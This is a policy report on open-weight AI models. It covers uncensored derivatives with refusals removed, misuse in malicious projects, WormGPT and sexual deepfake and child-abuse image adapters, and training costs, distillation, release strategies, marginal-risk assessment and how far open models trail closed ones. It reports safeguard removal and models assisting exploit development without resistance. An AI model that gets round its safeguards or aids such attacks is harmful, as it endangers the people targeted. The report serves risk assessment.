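The most active modifiers differ in whether they favor Chinese or Western models. One takes 61% of its base models from Chinese families, while two others take 83% and 69% from Western ones. This is evidence against the idea that modifiers seek out Chinese models for being Chinese, and 10a Labs concludes that they use Qwen because it is a widely used open family.

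Sokhansanj found that Qwen's share of uncensored models rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards. Qwen is Chinese, but the share for Gemma, an American model family, also rose, from 4.2% to 11.9%. Sokhansanj attributes both increases to practical advantages, such as Qwen's documentation and language coverage and Gemma's range of sizes. The number of uncensored models also tended to jump after major releases, regardless of who made them.

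Microsoft's Phi family is a possible exception. Its share fell from 3.5% to 1.4% even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions, and Sokhansanj suspects that its safeguards are harder to remove. A drop in Phi's general popularity could also explain the decline. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to calculate what fraction of each family's derivatives are uncensored, and none of the three studies does this. The evidence favours popularity over origin, but it is indirect.

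### Applications and misuse

Applications give a better idea than uploads do of how people use uncensored models. 10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 projects that use, recommend or default to one. Of these, 37% are general chatbots, 16% are cybersecurity tools and 16% are document-processing tools. Models from the Dolphin family power 30% of the projects. More projects mention Ollama, a program for running models at home that has its own model library, than direct downloads from Hugging Face.

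10a Labs classed 411 of the projects (25%) as explicitly malicious. This category covers tools for hacking, fraud and malware, but also the much broader class of content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 75% as "ambiguous" and none as benign. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review a smaller set of 229 projects by hand. The reviewers judged most of them benign and 14 (6%) malicious. Eleven of the 14 were for "not safe for work" role-play, including a chatbot that imitates Hitler, and three were for "not safe for work" storytelling. The two studies covered different projects, but a gap this wide suggests that the malicious share depends heavily on how researchers define "malicious".

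Most of the projects also have a small audience. The 1,643 in the larger study had about 11,600 stars in total (a star is GitHub's version of a bookmark), an average of about seven each.

Some direct evidence of criminal interest comes from Lin and colleagues, who searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that involved models without safeguards. Some listings advertised services, and others taught readers to build their own. WormGPT's sellers claimed to run it on GPT-J, an early EleutherAI model. Lin and colleagues count GPT-J among the models without safeguards, so the sellers would not have needed to remove any.

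Evidence about private users is anecdotal. The public-radio report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, published by WNYC, describes several people who said they had made pornography with altered models. It also cites an account from the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, of a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack. Nobody has established how often such attempts happen or whether the models' answers help.

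### Image models

The evidence of harm is much stronger for image models, because the images themselves are the harm and investigators can find and count them. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Two releases in 2022 help explain how this came about. In April, OpenAI released DALL-E 2 as a closed service. It had filtered sexual content out of the training data, and it blocked explicit requests. In August, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion. Its training data contained a substantial amount of pornography and some child abuse imagery, and users could switch off its content filter. People soon trained derivatives on sexual images, and others built simple apps around them. Kamachee,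 Casper and colleagues write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) that they know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of real individuals, whereas Stable Diffusion's derivatives became effective tools for it. The two models also differed in their training data, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in abuse came from the open weights.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 public derivatives, each made to generate images of an identifiable person. They had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and most were adapters, which people can train on an ordinary home computer. In a sample of about 2,000 models, 96% depicted women. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

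The researchers worked from the models' names, tags and descriptions and did not generate any images. Many of the models had labels that pointed to sexual use, in breach of the sites' rules, but not all are for that purpose. Downloads are an especially poor measure of harm here, because someone can download a model and never use it, or use it to make thousands of images.

Video is following the same pattern. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, and a site that archives Civitai's content to keep it out of moderators' reach, for derivatives of ten open video models. Alibaba's Wan 2.x family accounted for 62% of the results for sexual content and 41% of the results for other content, so much of its lead reflects its popularity. The choice of base model still seems to matter, since Mochi 1 accounted for 13.6% of the non-sexual results but only 0.7% of the sexual ones. The researchers searched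 for sexual content in general as a stand-in for images made without consent.

The best recent counts of child abuse imagery come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and works to have it removed. According to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), the charity's analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before. The analysts placed 65% of the videos in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos not made with AI. AI-generated material is still a small share of everything the charity handles.

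Reports from children are also rising. In the first half of 2026, a helpline that the IWF runs with the counselling service Childline received 420 reports of sexual images that the children in them believed to be faked, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. It received 397 in all of 2025. Neither set of figures separates images made with open models from those made with closed ones.

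The clearest evidence of derivatives comes from a single dark-web forum, where IWF analysts found 202 custom models on offer in December 2025, some trained to reproduce the likeness of known abuse victims. The British government has moved to outlaw such models, but the files are hard to remove once they circulate because adapters are small, easy to share privately and able to run offline. An adapter that someone trains at home and never shares will be missing from every count, and so will its images unless they reach an analyst.

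## Who can train a capable base model?

Few organisations can afford the chips needed to pretrain a capable language model, but fine-tuning the finished model can take just an afternoon on a few rented chips.

### The arithmetic of training

The rule is:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

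By this formula, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, 150,000 times less, because it uses 150,000 times fewer tokens.

Suppose a chip sustains 10^15 operations per second, which is roughly realistic for a current data-centre GPU, and rents for $4 an hour. Pretraining would take that chip 200 years and cost about $7 million, while fine-tuning would take just under twelve hours and cost $47. In practice, one chip lacks the memory to retrain all 70 billion weights, so someone fine-tuning the model would use several chips or train an adapter. The $7 million covers only the final pretraining run. An original developer also needs data, experienced staff and many smaller experiments, some of which fail.

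Most of the largest open models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. The formula then counts only the parameters in use. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion per token. The model is 40 times as large as the 70-billion-parameter model but needs only about 1.5 times as much compute per training token. Moonshot also credits the new design with making training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for Kimi K2, so the formula measures how much compute went into a model, not how capable the model is.

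Companies seldom publish enough to work out the compute exactly, but Mistral gave some figures for Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained it from scratch on 4,000 Nvidia GPUs over roughly two months. At the speed assumed above, that comes to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or three times the 70-billion-parameter example. The true figure is probably lower, because large clusters lose time to faults. Some laws impose duties on developers whose training compute passes a threshold.

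Very few organisations can train a capable model from scratch, but a great many people can modify one. Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). However, modifying a model to make it much more capable, as Cursor did with Composer 2, is still expensive.

### The companies behind the strongest open models

Ten companies made most of the prominent open-weight language models of late 2026. Four are Chinese (Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI), five are American (Amazon, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Meta) and one, Mistral, is French. The table lists a recent model from seven of them.

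| Developer | Model | Weights released | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Ergo | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion |
| Mistral | Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816 billion |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | about 120 billion |
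| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 235 billion |

Alibaba has since released Qwen3.5, in February 2026, and Z.AI's newest model in Lambert's timeline is GLM-5.3, from August. Google's Gemma 4 comes in much smaller sizes, including one with 31 billion parameters. Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models. Nvidia also bought Hugging Face in September for nearly $13 billion, Gillin reports, so one of the ten now owns the main platform where the others publish.

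Companies are releasing open-weight models in quick succession. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, according to Lv (2026), *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Less than three months later it put K3.1 Pro on its API, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the open release on 5 November. Ergo is the first open-weight model that Amazon developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Muse Spark Open activates 42 billion parameters per token, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that the model runs on a desktop computer, Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio. Someone who could not have trained such a model can therefore run it at home if they can afford the machine.

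These models differ widely in capability. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with seven other open models on twelve tests. On DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9% of the tasks, Ergo 74.2%, Mistral Large 4 59.1% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 3.7%. Among the open models, Ergo came first on all three of Amazon's internal tests, while Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on eight of the nine public ones. Amazon keeps the internal tasks out of its training data and considers them the more objective measure. But the tasks come from Amazon's own businesses, so they may favour a model Amazon built for that kind of work.

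When Mistral released the weights of Large 4, it called the model the best open-weight model for coding. Mistral reported a score of 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a command-line terminal, just ahead of GLM-5.3. Amazon later ran the same test and gave Large 4 30.1%, behind GLM-5.3 at 36.9% and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 63.3%. Moonshot had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights when Mistral made its comparison, which explains part of the disagreement. But the eleven-point difference between Large 4's two scores must come from how the two companies ran the test, so small gaps between these models' scores mean little.

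The list could also shrink. In December DeepSeek published a framework under which it may withhold the weights of its most capable future models, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported.

### What open communities have trained from scratch

Volunteers, non-profits and academic consortia have trained language models in public for years. BigScience, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers, released BLOOM in July 2022, and EleutherAI followed with the Pythia models in April 2023. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters but was trained on only about 366 billion tokens, so the formula gives roughly 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixteenth of the figure for the 70-billion-parameter example. The Pythia models were smaller than BLOOM. EleutherAI built them so that researchers could study how models change with size and as training proceeds, which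 requires access to the data and to versions saved during training.

Research institutes have since taken over much of this work. Ai2 released the first OLMo in February 2024, OLMo 2 that November and Olmo 3, which includes reasoning models, in November 2025. Lambert also lists Marin, an open project associated with Open Athena, among the current efforts that publish weights, data and code. OLMo is a community model in the sense that everything about it is public, but Ai2 trained it with paid staff and its own computing budget, not with volunteers.

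Public money can pay for larger runs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The model, Apertus, came out in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same figures as in the example above.

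Other groups have tried to do without a large cluster by spreading training over many sites. This is difficult because the chips ordinarily combine their adjustments to the weights after every step, which takes far faster connections than the internet provides. The usual solution is to let each site train alone for many steps before combining the results. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used this approach across three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, around a hundredth of the compute for Apertus. For INTELLECT-2, in 2025, however, the company started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models instead of training its own base model, and spread only the reinforcement learning across sites.

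The best-funded public projects are closer to the companies in training compute than their models' sizes suggest. Mistral Large 4 has fourteen times as many parameters as Apertus, but Mistral probably used no more than about three times as much compute to train it, and it activates fewer parameters per token than Apertus does. A government that can pay for Apertus could plausibly pay for a training run of Mistral's size.

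The gap in ability between community-trained models and the leading open ones is harder to measure, since neither Amazon nor Mistral included OLMo, Marin or Apertus in its comparison. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. OLMo meets that definition, so it cannot have been among the sixteen. These omissions suggest that people who compare leading open models do not regard the community-trained ones as competitors, but they don't show how many points or months behind the community-trained models are.

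Post-training probably accounts for a good part of the difference. Mistral raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41% with three weeks of additional reinforcement learning. This stage needs large collections of tasks with answers that software can check and engineers who know how to keep the training stable, neither of which comes with a grant of supercomputer time.

### Whose models do people download?

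Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025 to trace who supplies the models people use. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. This left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads. Then Stability AI's release of Stable Diffusion drew in thousands of people who trained and shared small additions to it. In the researchers' sample of the most popular models, companies' share of downloads fell from 69.2% up to 2022 to 37.0% in 2025. The share held by users with no listed affiliation rose from 16.5% to 38.7%, and the share held by groups that Hugging Face classes as communities rose from zero to 9.6%. The shares held by universities and non-profits stayed about the same.

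The other shift was from the United States to China. Automated software keeps downloading old models long after people have stopped using them, which distorts the figures, so the researchers also did a count limited to downloads within a year of a model's creation. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers' models accounted for 17.1% of these downloads and American developers' models for 15.8%, the first time China had led. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together accounted for about 14%. Downloads had been spreading across more developers since 2022, but by 2025 they were becoming more concentrated again.

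The gains by unaffiliated users don't necessarily mean that many more organisations can train a capable model, because these figures credit whoever uploaded a model, not whoever trained its base. LM Studio's community account, which repackages other developers' models, received 16.4% of the recent downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. But this explains only part of the change, since the share held by developers outside the top twenty still grew from about 20% to more than half when the researchers credited downloads to the developers of the base models.

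Size explains much of the rest. The median downloaded model in 2025 had only 406 million parameters, and a fifth of downloads were of models that generate text. Many of the others classify text or images, or convert them into numbers for a search engine. Training a 406-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, which the chip in the earlier example could finish in three days, so a single person can train such a model from scratch. The mean size of downloaded models rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025 because some users began downloading very large models that individuals cannot train.

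The growing reliance on such models also helps explain why models with public training data now account for a smaller share of downloads. Models whose developers disclose nothing about their data received 9.8% of downloads up to 2022 and 43.1% in 2025.

The records end in August 2025, before most of the models in the table above came out. More recent figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, suggest that China's lead has lasted. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most text there in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese companies built seven of those eight. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because its users and its selection of models are not typical.

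### Distillation

A developer with a smaller budget can also learn from a competitor's finished model. In distillation, the developer sends a stronger model (the teacher) many questions and tasks, collects the answers, discards the bad ones, and fine-tunes its own model (the student) on the rest. The teacher's developer may have spent months using reinforcement learning to train it to solve such tasks. Training the student on worked solutions takes far less compute than having it discover them by trial and error.

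Suppose a developer collects a million answers from a closed model through its API, averaging 2,000 tokens each, or two billion in total. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, puts the price of a million output tokens at $10 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The answers would cost $20,000 from GPT-6.1 Sol or $40,000 from Claude Opus 5.5, plus a smaller amount for the questions. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter student model on them would take 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or less than $1,000 of chip time at the rate assumed earlier.

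Distillation works only if the student model is already good enough to learn from the teacher's answers, so it saves much more on post-training than on pretraining. It also transfers only what shows up in those answers. Developers of closed models can hide the teacher's full reasoning, limit how much each customer uses, or close suspicious accounts.

The dispute over Chinese developers' use of distillation became prominent in January 2025, when OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. American developers and officials have since made similar accusations against other Chinese companies. They argue that distillation on this scale lets a competitor take the results of very expensive research for almost nothing, which weakens the incentive to pay for it. They also warn that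 a model trained on another model's solutions to coding problems can gain the skill without learning to refuse the requests that the other model refuses.

DeepSeek's researchers replied in their 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that they had not deliberately trained the model on OpenAI's outputs. They acknowledged that the web pages in their pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 could have learned from those answers indirectly. Defenders of Chinese developers add that distillation is a standard technique that American companies also use. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, give Nvidia's Nemotron as an example of models trained on DeepSeek's outputs. However, DeepSeek allows this by releasing its models under the MIT licence, whereas OpenAI does not allow it, so the objection is to taking outputs without permission rather than to distillation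 itself.

The two sides also disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on DeepSWE than any of the closed models, including Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2%. A model trained only by imitation would be unlikely to beat every plausible teacher, so Moonshot must have contributed a good deal of its own. But on Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, Kimi scored 13.1% and Fable 72.6%. Distillation might explain that gap if Kimi had copied short solutions without acquiring the underlying skill, but Amazon's own Ergo also scored far below Fable, at 20.5%. Test scores can't settle the question, and Moonshot and DeepSeek have not published the training data that could.

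Distillation also complicates any rule that depends on a model's lineage. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement, and Brand and Lambert found it unclear how the order would apply to models that other companies had fine-tuned from DeepSeek's models or distilled from their outputs. An investigator can compare a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the DeepSeek model it started from, but a distilled model may share no weights with DeepSeek's models.

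## Does it matter who releases a base model first?

Open model releases follow three main sequences. In a company-first release, a company trains a model and publishes the weights, and communities then modify it, as they did with Meta's Llama. In a community-first release, volunteers, a non-profit or a public consortium train and publish a model, as EleutherAI did with Pythia. In a closed-first sequence, a company offers a model only through its own service, and another developer later releases an open model that matches it.

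A release can fit more than one of these orders. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a company-first release for the people who modify it, but it also followed a closed model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

| | Company-first | Community-first | Closed-first |
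|---|---|---|---|
| Capability at release | High, often a few months behind the best closed models | Lower, and usually below the best open models from companies | A level that a closed model reached earlier |
| Time for testing | As long as the company chooses, often in private | Outsiders can test versions saved during training, but money is short | Months of use under one company's control before an open equivalent exists |
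| Training data | Usually secret | Usually public | Secret for the closed model; for the open one it depends on the developer |
| Warning users | A large audience, but no list of who has copies | A small audience, and no list either | The closed developer can fix its own service for everyone, but not the open model |
| Who answers for harm | A company with an address and assets | Sometimes a non-profit, sometimes nobody in particular | Each developer for its own model |

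When a closed model reaches a new level of capability before an open one does, people learn what that capability makes possible while one company can still watch for abuse and block accounts. Security teams can also use the closed model to fix weaknesses before anyone can run an equivalent without safeguards. But experience with the closed model reveals little about the open model that follows, which has its own flaws and often weaker refusals, so somebody still has to test it.

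Regardless of who releases a base model first, accountability is harder to establish once someone has modified it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that it is unclear who should be held responsible for an open model that someone has altered to cause harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) had already observed that developers and users of open models lacked settled norms for dividing responsibility for safety.

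### When a large company releases the model

A large company can pay for things that volunteers can't, such as months of expert testing and specialists in biology and computer security. It also has a reputation to lose and can be located if someone sues it. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) uses this to argue for more company releases. The United States has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, and safety research can need a lot of it, so Hedlin thinks American developers are best placed to develop safeguards that are hard to remove and to spread them through their own models. If they don't release models, people will build on whatever others release.

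Money makes careful testing possible, but a company still has to choose to spend it that way, and the record is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without resistance. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a similar result for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which was a few months behind the leading closed models in capability and much further behind in safety. Z.AI was more careful with the next version, GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, report that vetted security partners evaluated it before the company published the weights.

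The opposing argument is that a large company's release gives people capabilities that no community could have produced. People who remove refusals from models mostly don't train their own. By 10a Labs' count, about four-fifths of the uncensored repositories descend from four companies' models. Without those releases, the same people would have had to use much weaker models. Good testing doesn't fully answer this argument, because the tests cover only the model with its safeguards on, unless the company also tests what happens when someone removes them.

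A powerful open release can also affect the safeguards on closed models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, took competitors' models into account in their safety policies. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection, provided that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to stay more protective than the other developer. Under policies like these, a company that releases a capable model with weak safeguards could give its competitors a reason to weaken theirs, a risk that studying the open model alone would not reveal.

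### When a community releases the model

Community-trained models are usually weaker than the best open models from companies, so someone who wants to do harm gains little from them. Outsiders can also check their training data more easily. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, the public image dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, and confirmed that it included more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse. Thiel could do this because LAION, a volunteer-run non-profit, had published links to every image, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could have run the same search on the data for DALL-E 2.

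People could find the problem because the dataset was public. LAION took the dataset down and later published a cleaned version, but it could not do anything about the models that people had already trained on the old one.

The main worry about community releases is that preventing harm may be nobody's job. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group on the chat service Discord and did not become a formal non-profit until 2023. A group like that has no safety team, no one on call when a researcher reports a flaw, and few assets to pay damages. Its members can also leave. Communities often publish models that have only been pretrained, because researchers want to study them, so someone who wants to misuse one may not have to remove any refusal training.

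These weaknesses are avoidable. BigScience had public funding and released BLOOM under a licence that restricts harmful uses. It differs from a few friends with a rented cluster at least as much as it differs from a company.

### Four early cases

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the decision, the company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes how OpenAI used the nine months to study the risks, internally and with outside partners.

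In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full GPT-2 model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. This was six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and about eleven weeks before OpenAI released the full model, the last stage of its staged release. OpenAI reported minimal evidence of misuse by the end. Staging may have helped, but the copy was already available in full, so a more likely explanation is that GPT-2 was not very useful for doing harm.

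The next model, GPT-3, was harder to copy. OpenAI described the 175-billion-parameter model in May 2020 and kept its weights private. EleutherAI's volunteers released two smaller open counterparts, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in June 2021 and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, in February 2022. GPT-J performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size, so the delay at that size was about a year. The first open model as large as the full GPT-3 that anyone could download was BLOOM, released 26 months after OpenAI's paper.

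EleutherAI gave two main reasons for releasing its models. The first was that safety researchers outside the big companies needed a large model whose internals they could study. The second was that keeping the weights secret would protect little, because OpenAI had already shown that the method worked and anyone with enough money could repeat it. This second reason is a marginal-risk argument, made before the term became common in AI policy. Researchers did use the models widely, but so did people who misused them. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from a notoriously abusive 4chan board and had bots post thousands of the model's messages there. The sellers of WormGPT later claimed that it also ran on GPT-J. The marginal-risk argument is weaker for someone like Kilcher, who probably could not have trained his own model, than for a well-funded criminal group, which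 might have.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, four and a half months after OpenAI's closed DALL-E 2. It had planned to release the model in stages and first offered it only as a hosted service, but Solaiman notes that the weights leaked 12 days later. The sexual images that people made with its derivatives are the clearest harm in the four cases. It's hard to estimate how long an open equivalent would have taken to appear without Stability AI, because later open projects could learn from its work.

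Stable Diffusion also shows how unclear responsibility can be. Researchers at a Munich university and the start-up Runway developed the model, Stability paid for much of the computing, and LAION supplied the data. When Runway published version 1.5 that October, Stability asked Hugging Face to take it down and then withdrew the request.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a link to them on 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but people kept sharing copies. Kapoor and colleagues cite the case as evidence that restrictions on who may download a model are hard to enforce. Within two weeks of the leak, Stanford researchers had published Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA. They had spent less than $600 training it to follow instructions. About three months after Meta's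 announcement, a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-40B, the first openly licensed model in roughly the same class as the largest LLaMA.

Two US senators warned Meta that people could use the leaked model for spam, fraud and malware. No well-documented wave of such abuse followed. The leak's more lasting result was a large community of people who modified Llama models. Meta released Llama 2 openly that July.

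LLaMA also complicates the claim that communities could not have produced what companies release. Meta trained the largest version on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, only 1.4 times as much as a public consortium had already used to train BLOOM. The consortium mainly lacked the recipe, which was to train a smaller model than BLOOM on far more text.

In these cases, holding back the weights delayed an open equivalent by three months to two years, depending mainly on how much money and skill it took to make one. Harm did not follow the same pattern, since an image model much cheaper to train than GPT-3 caused more documented harm than any of the language models.

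### How to assess marginal risk

The question in all four cases is what would have happened without the release. Kapoor and colleagues' framework, which borrows from threat modelling in computer security, breaks this question into six steps. They work through it for sexual images that people make of others without consent:

1. **Identify the threat.** Say who would do what, and with what resources. Here individuals and online groups make images of people they know and of public figures.
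2. **Describe the existing risk.** People already made such images with Photoshop and face-swapping tools. One bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 before open image models became common.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit coordinates removal across platforms.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Open models let people without special skills make images of a particular person, and users can easily get around the built-in restrictions.
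5. **Ask how easily society can defend itself.** The base models run on phones and laptops, so stopping their spread is not feasible. Acting against derivatives made for this purpose is.
6. **State uncertainties and assumptions.** Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones they already have.

They conclude that open models add considerable risk here. Following the same steps, they reach the opposite conclusion about software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. Keeping a model closed would not have reduced the risk much either, because its developer can't easily tell a criminal looking for flaws from a security engineer doing the same.

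That second conclusion dates from February 2024 and assumes that defenders will keep their advantage as models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 test that casts some doubt on that conclusion. GLM-5.3, an open model, turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Writing an attack from a published fix is a different task from finding an unknown flaw, so the result does not directly contradict the 2024 assessment. It does show that anyone using the framework for cyber risk today would have to redo the steps.

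Kapoor and colleagues also used the framework to review seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six may still be correct, but they don't establish that open models add risk. Several of the framework's authors worked for organisations that release or host open models, including EleutherAI, Meta and Hugging Face, but readers can check each step for themselves.

They acknowledge three limits of the framework. It does not weigh risks against benefits, so it can't determine whether a model should be released. It covers only known threats. It can show where developers and platforms need to cooperate, but it can't make them do so.

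The NTIA used a similar test in its report on open weights. It counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, the risk from other technologies and smaller models, and the risk from weights already in circulation. The agency also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that might justify holding a model back may arrive only after its release.

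### Harm per month and months gained

A simple formula combines these considerations:

added harm = extra harm per month × months until an equivalent open model would have appeared anyway

Suppose that releasing Heron leads to two additional serious frauds a month (all figures here are invented). If no one else would have released an equivalent for 12 months, the release adds 2 × 12 = 24 frauds. If another developer would have released one after three months, the release adds 2 × 3 = 6. If an equivalent is already available, the release adds none.

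By this reasoning, who releases a model matters mainly because it affects the two numbers. A well-tested release may lower the first, if its safeguards survive modification. A release by a company far ahead of other open developers raises the second. A community that publishes a model weaker than existing open ones adds close to nothing in either case, even if it does no testing, unless the model is better at some particular harmful task.

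The formula leaves out several factors. Harm per month is unlikely to stay constant, because people need time to build derivatives and tools, as they did with Stable Diffusion. A release can also change when an equivalent model arrives, because other developers may copy its methods and catch up sooner, or decide that they no longer need to build their own. Two models with the same score on a general test can also differ greatly in how much they help with a specific crime.

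### How far open models trail closed ones

Several groups measured this lag in 2026. In July, AISI published its results for computer security in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI tracks the lag in both general and cyber capability. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks. All three measure the lag as the age of the closed models that open models have caught up with.

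| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a general index | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo's score on the same index | 177 days |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
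| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of the tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, Raschka looked for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, only because 29 days had passed. At their release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

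AISI gave the models 70 short security tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The simulated network had no one defending it, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

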